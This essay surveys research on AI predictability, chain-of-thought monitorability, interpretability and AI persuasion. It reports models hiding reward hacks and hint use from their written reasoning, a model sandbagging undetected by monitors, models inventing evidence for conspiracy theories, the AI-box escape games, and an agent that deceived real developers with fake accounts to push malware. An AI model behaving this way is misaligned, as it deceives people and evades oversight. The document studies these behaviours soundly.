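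A good explanation should make new cases predictable. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found some evidence that a model's internal activity on a question before fine-tuning could predict how badly the model would answer that question afterwards.

Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) set a stricter test in *Alignment Forecasting*. They fine-tuned 17 models on 32 datasets and used multiple-choice questions to measure 16 kinds of failure, such as deception and sycophancy. Forecasters estimated the probability that a given dataset would noticeably increase a given failure in a given model. The researchers reserved the five most capable models, and datasets the forecasters had not seen, for the final test.

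The researchers scored the forecasts partly by how well they ranked the cases. The score is the chance that a forecaster gives a higher probability to a random case in which the failure appeared than to one in which it did not. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. Leading AI models that read 100 of the training examples scored between 0.48 and 0.65. Models that forecast how training would affect them did worse than guessing.

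The researchers' own method scored 0.80. An AI model reads the dataset and rates how strongly and how broadly the data pushes towards misbehaviour. A statistical formula then combines these ratings with how common the failure is and how prone the model being trained already was to it. Nearly all of the method's success came from the breadth rating, which is consistent with the idea that training shifts a model's whole character.

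The new method predicted failures much better than chance, but not well enough to rely on. Failures appeared in about 22% of test cases, so a forecaster who gave a probability of 22% every time would have an average squared error of about 0.17. The method reduced this to 0.13. The test also used multiple-choice questions, which are only a proxy for how a model behaves in open conversation.

Some training effects have no human counterpart that could help designers predict them. In *subliminal learning*, a model picks up a preference from data that seems unrelated to it, such as lists of numbers. In *From Data to Behavior*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) tried to predict this effect for datasets from which people and AI models had removed every visible reference to the preference. They averaged a model's internal activity over the dataset and added this average to the model's activity while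 it answered questions. The results for Qwen3-14B were as follows:

| Preference in the data | Before training | Predicted | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pandas | 13.4% | 25.8% | 30.0% |
| The United Kingdom | 5.4% | 13.0% | 11.2% |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4% | 22.0% | 98.4% |
| New York City | 75.8% | 83.0% | 3.4% |

The method predicted the right direction in three of four cases, but it greatly underestimated the effect for Reagan and was badly wrong about New York. The researchers also tried several strengths of the added activity and reported the best result, a choice a real forecaster could not make in advance.

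### How much does written reasoning reveal?

Developers who cannot predict what a model will do may still be able to follow its reasoning as it works. Many recent models write out their reasoning before the answer, called a *chain of thought*. METR relied on chains of thought to investigate the attack on Hugging Face. Their value depends on two properties that people often confuse. A chain of thought is *faithful* if it describes the process that produced the answer, and *monitorable* if it contains enough information for a reader to detect misbehaviour, even if it leaves out much else.

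In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Anthropic tested whether models' written reasoning discloses what influenced their answers. The researchers gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured a particular answer. If a model switched to the suggested answer when the hint was present, the hint had evidently influenced it, and the researchers checked whether the written reasoning mentioned it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of such cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. Reasoning that omitted the hint was longer on average than reasoning that mentioned it, so the models were not omitting it to save space.

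In a second experiment, researchers trained models on tasks in which a flaw in the scoring gave full marks for certain wrong answers. The models learned to exploit the flaw in more than 99% of cases, but in five of the six sets of tasks they mentioned it less than 2% of the time. They often wrote an argument for the wrong answer instead.

Models can also give faulty reasons when nobody has planted a hint. In 2025 Iván Arcuschin and colleagues asked models paired questions, such as whether one river is longer than another and then whether the second is longer than the first. Models sometimes answered yes to both and gave a plausible argument each time. GPT-4o mini gave contradictory answers like these in 13% of pairs, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so in only 0.04% when it reasoned at length first.

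Hints on multiple-choice questions are a severe test of whether a chain of thought is complete, because a model can use a hint without writing about it. In August 2025 METR reported experiments with hints so complicated that a model had to work through them in writing to use them. The written reasoning then almost always showed that the model had used the hint. Planning a long and difficult act of sabotage probably also requires writing, so a chain of thought may leave out the most when the stakes are lowest.

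A model's chain of thought may not show what is causing its behavior. For example, strengthening a "desperate" vector in Claude Sonnet 4.5 made it cheat, but its reasoning stayed composed.

Monitorability can also decline from one model to the next. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledges that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra, released on 3 September 2026, was harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra had more control over what it wrote in its chain of thought and was less likely to include incriminating information there. When testers instructed it to avoid detection, it could deliberately underperform in evaluations without the monitors noticing, and it sometimes completed sabotage tasks undetected. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the more detailed model card, which calls the decrease "substantial".

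OpenAI stresses that these findings come mostly from tests in which people told the model to evade monitoring. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal programming tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. That is encouraging, but flags may have fallen partly because monitoring has become harder. For example, if Sol had misbehaved in 100 tasks and monitors had caught 80, while Astra had misbehaved in 60 and monitors had caught 40, flags would have halved but misbehaviour would have fallen by only 40%.

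The decline was partly foreseeable. Gizmodo notes that several OpenAI researchers, including its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, co-wrote a 2025 paper that called chains of thought a valuable but "fragile" way to watch AI agents. They are fragile partly because developers may find it more efficient to let a model do more of its reasoning without writing it down. Astra uses a *looped Transformer*, which passes its internal activity through the same layers several times before it produces the next word fragment, so more calculation can take place between one written fragment and the next.

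According to Fortune (2026), several safety experts worried less about Astra itself than about the precedent it set. They feared other companies would take the technique further, until people could no longer follow any of a model's reasoning. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who runs the AI Futures Project, urged Pachocki to lead work on an industry standard for monitorability.

### Reading the network directly

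Researchers in *interpretability* instead try to examine the calculations themselves. They have the complete list of a network's weights and can record all its internal activity, but the numbers have no labels, so having them is a little like having a recording of every nerve cell in a brain.

In March 2025, Jack Lindsey, Emmanuel Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic published a method called *circuit tracing*. They trained a more readable network, whose features tend to stand for recognisable concepts, to imitate the internal calculations of Claude 3.5 Haiku. For a given prompt, they graphed which features activated which others on the way to the answer. They checked the graph by suppressing or replacing features in the original model.

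Researchers asked a language model for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The model activated features for Texas and then answered "Austin". When the researchers replaced the Texas features with ones for California, it answered "Sacramento". This is good evidence that the model was reasoning in two steps, since a memorised answer would not have changed in that way.

The method also revealed planning. The model had to complete a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". Features for the word "rabbit" were active before the model wrote the second line, which ended with that word. When the researchers suppressed those features, the model wrote a different line, ending in "habit".

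A model can learn to explain a task differently from how it performs it. To add 36 and 59, Claude 3.5 Haiku used one pathway to estimate the sum and another to work out its last digit, then combined the results to get 95. When researchers asked how it had found the answer, it described the school method of adding the units and carrying the 1.

These examples are successes, and the Anthropic researchers reported that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even in those cases, they reported, the graphs captured only part of the mechanism. The graphs don't show how the model selects which earlier words to attend to, and they leave some of its activity unexplained. A prompt of a few dozen words could take a person several hours to analyse. If 50 words take two hours and the work grows in proportion to the length, an agent's 50,000-word record would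 take 2,000 hours, or about a year of full-time work.

Readable features are not always the most useful either. In the same month, a team at Google DeepMind reported that detectors built on sparse autoencoders were worse than a simpler method at recognising harmful requests in unfamiliar forms. The team then gave research on sparse autoencoders lower priority.

In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic ran a more practical test, in which investigators had to find a fault in a model without knowing in advance what it was. The researchers had trained the model to exploit mistakes in the scoring system that supplied its rewards. For example, it put chocolate in recipes where it did not belong because it had learned that the scoring system rewarded this. Four teams had three days to discover what was wrong. The three that could examine the model's weights and training data succeeded,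 while the fourth, which could only converse with the model, failed.

So developers have an advantage over outsiders, but the successful teams knew there was something to find. Interpretability already helps developers check a particular suspicion, such as whether a "toxic persona" feature or an emotion vector has become active. It is still far from giving them a complete list of a model's reasons, so a motive nobody thought to look for could go unnoticed.

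### Are people any easier to read?

People's reasoning is also hard to read, and their own explanations of it are often wrong. In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described an experiment in which shoppers chose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers strongly favoured the pair furthest to the right, but none mentioned its position as a reason, and almost all denied that it could have mattered. A model does much the same when it follows a hint but gives other plausible reasons for its answer.

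People still predict one another fairly well by using their own minds as a model and considering what they know of the person's habits and past behavior. But this method tends to bias them toward expecting others to choose as they would. In another experiment from 1977, Lee Ross and colleagues asked students to walk around campus wearing a large advertising board. Those who agreed estimated that 62% of other students would agree, while those who refused estimated that 33% would.

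The method can fail completely in an unfamiliar situation. In the early 1960s the psychologist Stanley Milgram asked psychiatrists how many people would obey an experimenter's orders to give a stranger what seemed to be dangerous electric shocks. The psychiatrists predicted that about one person in a thousand would continue to the highest voltage. In his first published experiment, 26 of 40 people did. AI safety researchers later misjudged a model trained on insecure code just as badly.

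Predicting a language model by analogy with oneself works to the extent that the model imitates people. The analogy could have suggested that training a model on sabotage would produce a saboteur. It does not help with a model that comes to like pandas after training on unrelated text, or with one that adds numbers through two separate pathways. Anyone who relies on the analogy therefore needs to know when the model has stopped behaving like a human character, and they cannot tell this from how fluent its replies are.

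Researchers can test a model in ways that nobody can test a person. They can restart it from the same point thousands of times, change one word of its instructions, or suppress a feature and see what it does differently. But misjudging a model can have wider effects than misjudging one employee, because a developer may run millions of copies at once, and whatever the developer failed to foresee in one copy is probably present in all of them.

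## How far can an AI change people's minds in conversation?

Yudkowsky had little evidence for his claim about AI's influence on people beyond a role-play, the AI-box experiment. Researchers have since run controlled experiments on AI persuasion with tens of thousands of people. In text, AI systems were more persuasive than every group of human experts the researchers recruited. But a single conversation changed people's views only modestly on average, and most of the effect was gone within a year.

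### How researchers measure persuasion

In a typical experiment, participants rate how far they agree with a statement, such as a policy proposal, from 0 to 100. A computer then randomly assigns each of them either to talk to a persuader or, in the control group, to chat about something unrelated. Afterwards they all rate the statement again.

The control group is needed because people's answers can change even when nobody tries to persuade them, for instance because the first rating made them think. Random assignment makes the groups similar on average, so a clear difference between their final ratings must come from the conversations. If both groups start at 50, and the persuaded group ends at 64 and the control group at 51, the persuader's effect is 13 percentage points.

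An average effect of 10 points can mean that everyone moved by 10, or that one person in five moved by 50 and the rest did not move. People may also think more highly of a message without changing their view of the policy, as *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues* explains.

### AI against expert persuaders

Early AI systems were, on average, no more persuasive than people. In *This House Debates AI*, the language model Llama 3.1 405B won 51.2% of 100 debates against 20 experienced debaters. Krywko (2025), in *Researchers find what makes AI chatbots politically persuasive*, judged that political chatbots still fell far short of the superhuman persuasion that OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, had predicted about two years earlier.

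In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) then set AI systems against skilled people who had strong reasons to win. They ran four experiments, in which the persuaders held 18,978 conversations with 6,923 participants, and published their plans before collecting the data. In the first three experiments, each participant discussed one of ten British policy proposals by text for a median of 14 minutes. The researchers did not tell participants whether their partner was a person or an AI. The AI persuaders included Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Grok 4.20.

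The weakest human persuaders were 132 ordinary people from a recruitment website. Another 87 were the winners of a four-round persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants. The 56 elite debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. The debaters chose the ten proposals themselves and had about eight hours of paid research time. The best persuaders in the selected groups won prizes of up to £1,000, and the tournament winners and debaters also earned a bonus based on how well they did relative to the AI. A later experiment added 19 professional canvassers from a British fundraising firm, who had typically held about 10,000 such conversations in their careers.

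| Human persuaders | Their effect (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament-selected laypeople | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The AI's effect was therefore about 13 points. Its lead over the debaters is unlikely to be due to chance, since the 95% confidence interval (the range of values most compatible with the data) ran from 3.1 to 6.1 points. When Hackenburg and colleagues estimated each persuader's effect separately in the first two experiments, even the best human, a debater, reached only 9.9 points. The AI also led on all ten proposals. Among participants who had opposed the position at first, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24–34% after talking to a person.

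People lose no money by changing their answer in a survey, so the fourth experiment involved real money. Participants talked to Claude Opus 4.6 or to one of 18 canvassers from the same firm, which had raised more than £800,000 for Save the Children between 2016 and 2023. Participants could then give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. The canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence compared with a conversation about something else, while the AI raised it by 21.3 pence, more than three times as much.

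Participants rated the AI as more empathetic than the canvassers, too, though such ratings describe only how its messages came across.

### Coaching the humans and slowing the AI

Forty-three of the debaters returned for the second experiment. They first spent two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool. The tool let them chat with the AI, read its instructions and see how far each of their earlier conversations had shifted the other person's view. They could also pick any point in an old conversation and see what the AI would have written in their place.

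After the coaching, their messages were 19% longer and contained more factual claims, but their effect grew by only 1.0 point, which could easily be chance. In an analysis that compared each group only with the AI conversations in its own experiment, the AI's lead was 6.0 points before the coaching and 4.1 after.

The AI had an obvious advantage because it wrote about 294 words per reply in less than a second, while the debaters had written 54 words in about 95 seconds. So the researchers also tested the AI at human length and speed. They delayed its replies by about 92 seconds on average and adjusted its target length every day to keep the overall average near 51 words.

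Under these limits, the AI's lead over the coached debaters disappeared, with an estimated difference of 0.0 points (confidence interval −1.7 to 1.6). Participants exchanged about as many messages with the slow AI as with the fast one, so the limits did not remove the lead by cutting conversations short.

This makes it unlikely that the AI won through unusual insight into people. When it was limited to the same number of words and amount of time as a human debater, it persuaded about as well as an elite debater who had just been coached. We can't tell from the experiment whether length or speed mattered more, because the researchers restricted both at once. The result is also less reassuring in practice, because people who deploy a persuasive AI have little reason to slow it down.

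### Facts, volume and accuracy

Hackenburg and colleagues think the AI was more persuasive because it made more factual claims. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation at full speed and about 12 under the limits. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims (on a logarithmic scale) accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect. Once the researchers adjusted for it, they could no longer detect a difference between AI and human persuaders. Under the limits, participants' ratings of how strong the arguments were and how much they had learned also fell most, while their feeling that the AI understood them fell less.

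The number of claims is probably not the whole explanation. Coaching raised the debaters' claims by 1.6 per conversation, or 54%, which implies a rise from about 3 to 4.6. The slowed AI made more than twice as many claims as the coached debaters but was no more persuasive. No one varied the number of claims while keeping everything else the same. Long, fast messages may also leave readers less time to think of objections.

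An earlier and larger project supports the emphasis on information. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had 19 models try to persuade 76,977 British adults on 707 political issues, using one of eight strategies assigned at random. Models told only to be as persuasive as possible moved people by 8.3 points, and models told to concentrate on facts and evidence moved them by 10.6. Two techniques with a good reputation among campaigners did worse than the plain instruction: reframing an issue in terms of the other person's moral values, and "deep canvassing", which relies on listening and sharing personal stories.

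Each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points of extra persuasion. Extra claims seem to add less when there are already many. In the 2026 experiments, the AI at full speed made about 25 more claims than the slowed one and was 4.2 points more persuasive, or about 0.17 points per extra claim.

In Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*, Jillian Fisher, an expert on AI and society, said it is an open question why facts make chatbots more persuasive but don't do the same for humans. The 2026 experiments suggest the difference may be smaller than it looked, because human persuaders who made more claims also did better. Humans may just be unable to recall and type enough facts in the time they have.

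Emotional pressure, by contrast, may be overrated. In *How Much Does Persuasion Strategy Matter?*, Petrova, Sokol and State (2026) analysed 1,017 conversations in which one person asked another to donate to charity. People donated in 33% of the conversations in which the persuader tried to make them feel guilty and in 56% of the others. Persuaders may have tried guilt mainly on people who were already reluctant, so this doesn't prove that guilt backfires.

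An AI that persuades people with factual claims may make false ones. In the 2025 project, 81% of the models' claims were broadly accurate. But when a version of GPT-4o from March 2025 concentrated on information, its share of accurate claims fell from 78% to 62%. GPT-4.5's fell from 70% to 56% in one experiment. The settings that made models most persuasive generally also made them less truthful.

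The false claims were probably a by-product of pushing models to give many facts, not the cause of the persuasion. When the researchers told a model to make up information, it made more false claims but persuaded no better. A model pushed for many facts seems to run out of accurate ones.

In the 2026 experiments, participants did little to filter out false claims. The proportion of a persuader's claims that were false was almost unrelated to whether participants thought the persuader had lied (a correlation of 0.05). False claims were also associated with as much persuasion as true ones, and with as strong a feeling of having learned something.

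### Elections

Hause Lin and colleagues tested whether chatbots could change people's views of political candidates, in experiments published in *Nature* in December 2025. In the United States, Trump supporters who talked to a chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris moved almost 4 points towards her, according to Brewminate, and Harris supporters who talked to a pro-Trump chatbot moved just over 2 points towards him. In Canada and Poland, the average shift was about 10 points. Americans may have moved less because they already had firm opinions about two familiar candidates.

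*Political persuasion by artificial intelligence* reports that the chatbots were much less persuasive when Lin's team forbade them to use factual claims. Vargiu and Nai (2025), in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, note that the chatbots' facts were less accurate when they supported right-wing positions, even though they had been instructed to be truthful. Nature Asia (2025) adds that participants knew the AI would try to persuade them, so real voters might react differently.

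### Conspiracy theories

Experiments on conspiracy theories test more directly whether AI persuades better when it is right. In 2024, Thomas Costello and colleagues showed that a conversation with an AI could weaken people's belief in such theories, and the effect was still there two months later. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI can strengthen these beliefs as effectively as it weakens them. They asked 3,996 Americans to each name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then told the AI to argue for or against it. An automatic fact-check rated 91% of the theories false.

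| AI persuader | Change in belief when it argued for the theory | Change when it argued against |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with its safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| Standard GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| GPT-4o, told to use only accurate claims | +4.6 | −11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 |

These figures compare people's beliefs before and after the conversation. The researchers didn't include a control group because beliefs had hardly changed in the control groups of earlier studies of this kind.

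The AI was not consistently more persuasive when it argued for the truth, and GPT-4o's standard safeguards made little difference. Telling it to be accurate helped. Sometimes it started collecting accurate facts and ended up arguing against the theory. When it argued for a theory under this instruction, it still persuaded people somewhat by choosing true facts and leaving out their context. Philosophers and psychologists call this *paltering*, and a fact-checker who examines one claim at a time will miss it.

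Unlike the other three models, GPT-5.2 mostly argued against the theories even when instructed to promote them, and belief fell by 14.0 points. A capable model can evidently have a robust inhibition against this kind of deception. But that depends on its developer, since the other models made many false claims when the researchers allowed them to invent evidence.

Two other findings are encouraging. After each conversation that promoted a theory, a second AI corrected the false claims. In the first experiment, these corrections reduced belief by 19.2 points, to below its level before the conversation. The share of participants who would publish a post supporting a theory fell by 23.9 percentage points after an AI had argued against it. That share rose by less than 9 points after Claude or Grok had argued for a theory, and the rise could be due to chance.

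An AI can also persuade when few facts are known. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (Costello, Rabb and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments run in the days after the attempted assassination of Donald Trump in July 2024 and the killing of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. The participants already believed that some conspiracy was behind the event. Compared with an unrelated chat, a conversation with the AI reduced belief by 7.0 points in the Trump case and 7.5 in the Kirk case. It also worked better than a list of the known facts. Almost nothing was known about Trump's attacker, so the AI relied less on evidence than it does with old theories. It more often urged caution while the facts were unclear, or asked what evidence would change the person's mind.

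### Does it help to know the person?

Many people fear that an AI with access to personal data could find what would most easily persuade each person. Some earlier studies seemed to support this. *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* reports that people rated AI-written political messages as more persuasive when the messages matched their own ideology, and would give somewhat more money to politicians who used matching messages. The difference was about $2 out of $100 for each standard deviation in how liberal a person was.

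In a May 2025 study, Francesco Salvi and colleagues had people debate either a human or GPT-4. Some debaters received basic information about their opponent, such as age, sex, job and political affiliation, according to Reason's *AI Chatbots Might Already Be Better Than Humans at Debating*. The researchers found that GPT-4 was clearly more persuasive than human debaters only when it had this information.

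Larger experiments have found much smaller gains from personalisation. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found that tailored messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. In the 2025 project on British politics, Hackenburg and colleagues tried three methods of personalisation, including extra training on participants' attitudes and nine facts about their background. The average gain was 0.43 points, and no method added more than 1 point in any experiment.

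One likely reason is that an AI in conversation can already respond to whatever the other person writes, so a short profile adds little. A much longer record, such as years of someone's private messages, might be more useful, but none of these experiments gave the AI one.

Training a model specifically to persuade had larger effects. The researchers trained a second model to predict how much each reply would change a person's mind, then had the chatbot write at least 12 replies and send the one predicted to persuade most. This raised the effect of a small, freely available model from about 6 points to about 9, which matched a much larger version of GPT-4o. Making models bigger also helped, but a tenfold increase in computing power added only about 1.6 points. A group with little money could therefore build a fairly persuasive system without the safeguards that a large company might add.

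### How long the effects last

In the 2025 project, 36–42% of the immediate effect remained one month after participants talked to GPT-4o about politics. A follow-up survey in September 2026 covered 2,782 of the people who had discussed policies in the contest with expert humans, five to ten months after their conversations. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. The AI still led, but by only 1.5 points.

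The effect on donations seems to have faded completely. When participants received another £1 about four and a half months later, those who had talked to the AI or to a canvasser did not give detectably more than the control group.

The experiments on recent events had mixed results. Two months after the first attempt on Trump's life, police found a gunman at one of his golf courses. People who had talked to the AI about the first attempt had about half the odds of believing that the truth about the second would stay hidden. After Charlie Kirk was killed, a similar follow-up about a mass shooting at a Michigan church found no such effect, although participants scored 3.3 points lower on conspiracy beliefs in general.

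Nobody knows how long a false belief from an AI would last if no one corrected it, because the researchers who created such beliefs had an ethical duty to correct them at once. It is also unclear whether repeated conversations, like those that daily chatbot users have, would sustain an effect.

### How much would this matter outside an experiment?

A fair objection is that the participants were volunteers paid to read long messages about politics, whereas most people would close the window. If a campaign persuaded 2% of voters to talk to its AI for 14 minutes, and the AI moved them by 13 points, the average shift across all voters would be only 0.26 points, and less than 0.04 once the effect had fallen to 1.9. Hackenburg and colleagues agree that reaching people may matter more than persuading them well. But they note that hundreds of millions of people already talk to chatbots every week,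 sometimes about politics, and that campaigns reportedly use AI to exchange text messages with voters.

Participants may also have given the answers they thought the researchers wanted. The control group does not rule this out, because its members had no persuader to please. The money people gave away is better evidence against it, and so are the later surveys, since politeness is unlikely to last ten months. But this evidence shows only that part of the effect was real, because politeness could have inflated the immediate 13 points without affecting the 1.9 points that remained.

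The human persuaders also worked under unfamiliar conditions. To keep AI-written text out of their conversations, the researchers did not let them paste in prepared text or begin typing before the other person had replied. Canvassers are also used to talking rather than typing. Two studies that the researchers cite found that video and attentive listening added little or no persuasion. This makes it less likely that the text format held the persuaders back, but nobody has yet run the same contest face to face. The persuaders were also strangers to the participants, and a friend or family doctor might do much better than a debater.

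Most of the experiments also presented only one side. Real voters hear from opponents, relatives and the news, and the success of the corrections suggests that a reply can undo much of an AI's effect, provided somebody makes one. If both sides have equally persuasive systems, their effects may largely cancel out, but a company that controls the best systems could decide which causes they will argue for.

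These effects are far from control over a person. Slightly more than half of those who opposed a policy still did not support it after talking to the AI. Most of the policies were not central to anyone's life, and participants in the donation experiment could give away at most £1. None of these experiments tested whether an AI could get someone to break the law, betray an employer or act against their own interests.

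But averages can understate the danger for some people. Costello and colleagues pooled their four experiments and estimated that the difference between hearing an AI argue for a theory and hearing it argue against one was 17.5 points for the least movable quarter of participants and 39.1 for the most movable. People who trusted AI moved further in both directions, while frequent users of AI were harder to move. One participant began 49% confident that the government was spraying chemicals from aircraft to control people's behaviour. After standard GPT-4o invented evidence for the theory, the participant was 99% confident and wrote that people needed to stand up to those in power. The participant's confidence fell to 10% after the correction.

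## When does conversational influence make a system dangerous?

An AI that moves someone's opinion by 13 points out of 100 has helped them if they were wrong before. Whether this influence is harmful depends on who uses it and why. A system might manipulate people to reach its own goal, or people might use a system to manipulate each other. A chatbot might also harm its user unintentionally, by agreeing too readily or by being so pleasant that the user finds it hard to stop talking to it. The oldest evidence about systems that pursue their own goals comes from a game.

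### The AI-box games

In 2002 Yudkowsky was arguing with people who proposed keeping any dangerous AI on a sealed computer that could communicate only by text. They were sure they could refuse to release it, whatever it wrote, so he offered to play the AI himself. The other player, the gatekeeper, could decide in advance to refuse, and would win $10 for still refusing after at least two hours of private online chat.

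Yudkowsky won two games that year, against Nathan Russell in March and David McFadzean in July, and then wrote rules for future players. The gatekeeper has to release the AI knowingly and voluntarily. Tricking them into typing the words doesn't count, nor does getting them to accept a blueprint that a real AI could use to escape. The AI player may not offer real money or make real threats, but may lie about anything inside the story. If the gatekeeper tests the AI's cure for cancer, for example, the AI player decides the result. The gatekeeper may ignore every argument and even drop out of character, but must keep talking until the time is up.

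Yudkowsky later played three more games for larger sums. He won the first and lost the other two, then stopped because he disliked the person he became when he was losing. Three wins in five games are compatible with a true success rate from about 15% to 95%. The larger sums may have made the gatekeepers more stubborn. But even if the stakes made no difference, there would be a 30% chance that both of his losses would fall among the three games played for more money.

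The players may reveal only the result, unless both agree to say more. Yudkowsky thinks people who read a transcript would decide the argument would never have worked on them, and would go on thinking themselves immune. But the secrecy also prevents anyone from learning why the gatekeepers gave in. A gatekeeper might have found the AI's case overwhelming, or might have reasoned that releasing a fictional AI hurts nobody and would make people take the danger seriously. Yudkowsky has said only that he used no special trick and did it "the hard way". One gatekeeper still favoured confining AIs after releasing him.

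The essay *What The Lord of the Rings Teaches Us About AI Alignment* doubts that Yudkowsky could talk a prison guard into freeing him within a few hours. Guards rarely release prisoners, even those cleverer than themselves. A guard who did so would probably lose their job, whereas Yudkowsky's first gatekeeper lost $10.

Other people's games have had mixed results. In *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again! (And won—Twice!)*, Tuxedage reports playing once in each role and winning both times. *i played as ai in ai box and it was generally frustrating* describes a loss to a gatekeeper who found the game uninteresting. Players choose whether to publish their results, so nobody can calculate a success rate from such reports.

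The rules also exclude precautions that real guards could take. A gatekeeper may not consult friends or a committee, and if they ask for a week to think, the AI player can announce that the week has passed. Yudkowsky himself calls the results "strictly anecdotal evidence". They suggest that some people overestimate how firmly they will refuse, which would matter if a single escape were disastrous, but they are weak evidence of how often a real guard would give in.

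### An agent with false identities

In July 2026 an AI agent put pressure on real people who had not agreed to take part in a test. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing whether agents could retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated computer network. It had given the agents internet access and switched off the filters that normally block hacking. According to *Claude Mythos 5 made fake accounts to push malware on real developers* (Constantin, 2026), an error in the instructions also ruled out the route that AISI had intended the agent to take.

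After other routes failed, an agent running on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 noticed that a machine in the test network contacted GitHub, a site where programmers share code. The agent wrongly concluded that it could take over its target by infecting myNetwork, a project whose developer had nothing to do with the test. So it created a GitHub account and submitted malicious code to the project as a proposed improvement.

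SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* reports that Sinan Can Demir, a student in Texas, then warned the project's maintainer that the code was malicious. The agent altered the code, claimed that the harmful part was left over from private testing, and kept asking the maintainer to accept the change. It then used another account it had created to pose as a myNetwork user who had checked the code and found it useful. Demir, who did not know he was arguing with an AI, began to doubt his own conclusion. He ran the code in an isolated environment and confirmed that it was malicious. The maintainer refused the change.

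Any influence the second account had on Demir came from making one opinion look like two, since it gave him no new evidence about the code. The persuasion experiments did not test this kind of influence, because each participant talked to only one partner. Demir's defence, running the program, depended little on how well anyone argued, because the program would do the same thing however many accounts praised it.

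AISI's *Incident Report* also describes messages in which the agent urged people, or their AI coding tools, to run malicious files. In all, AISI counted 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs with seven models. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took such actions in nine of its 43 runs. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but admitted that in several cases the outcome had depended on people being alert.

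AISI concluded that the agent deceived people to finish its task, much as the agents that attacked Hugging Face that month were trying to fool a scorer. Nobody told the first agent to deceive anyone, and nothing suggests that it wanted power over the maintainer. The instructions did not forbid social engineering (tricking people into breaching security), and AISI had assumed that models trained to behave well would avoid it without being told.

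In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) ran simulated copies of the test to find out whether the agent knew that its targets were real. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was targeting were part of the simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when researchers asked it directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. Results for other companies' models were similar but less pronounced.

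In a different comparison, Anthropic restarted the incident from a point in the original record. Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of these replays and three other models did so in 0–13%, Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*. Restraint evidently varies a great deal between models, but the replays do not show how they would compare on a fresh task, because the single starting point came from Mythos 5's own record and may suit that model's usual behavior better than the others'.

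### The arithmetic of many targets

An attacker who can approach many people can succeed even if most of them refuse. Suppose that an agent has a 5% chance of persuading any one employee to give it a password, and that one password is enough. If it approaches 20 employees, the chance that all of them refuse is 0.95^20, or about 36%, so it has about a 64% chance of success.

If two people must both agree before the agent gets access, its chance with any pair is 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.25%. The same 20 employees make ten pairs, and the chance that at least one pair agrees is 1 − 0.9975^10, or about 2.5%. Requiring a second person's consent makes the attack about 26 times less likely to succeed.

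These figures apply only if each person's answer is independent of everyone else's. Suppose instead that the agent has a single argument, with a 5% chance of convincing everybody and a 95% chance of convincing nobody. Approaching 20 people is then no better than approaching one, so the agent's chance of success falls from 64% to 5%. With the two-person rule, however, its chance rises from 2.5% to 5%, because the second person adds no protection if whatever convinces one member of a pair also convinces the other.

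Shared beliefs have a weaker effect of the same kind. Suppose everyone in half the teams has a 10% chance of giving in, perhaps because they all think the security rules are silly, and nobody in the other teams ever gives in. The average employee still has a 5% chance of giving in. But the average chance that two people from the same team both give in is half of 0.10 × 0.10, or 0.5%, double the earlier 0.25%. A second signature therefore gives more protection if the two people have different training and loyalties.

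People also influence one another. If the agent has a 5% chance of persuading one employee, and that employee's support raises the chance of persuading a colleague from 5% to 30%, the chance of persuading both is 1.5%. With ten such pairs, the chance of persuading both people in at least one pair is about 14%. The agent in the GitHub case tried something like this, using its second account instead of first persuading a real person.

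The calculation also leaves out what people do after they refuse. Suppose that one refusal in five leads to a report that ends the attack. Each approach then has a 5% chance of succeeding, a 19% chance of ending the attack and a 76% chance of letting it continue. Over 20 approaches, the agent's chance of success falls from 64% to about 21%. Demir's public warning protected him and also reached the person who had to decide.

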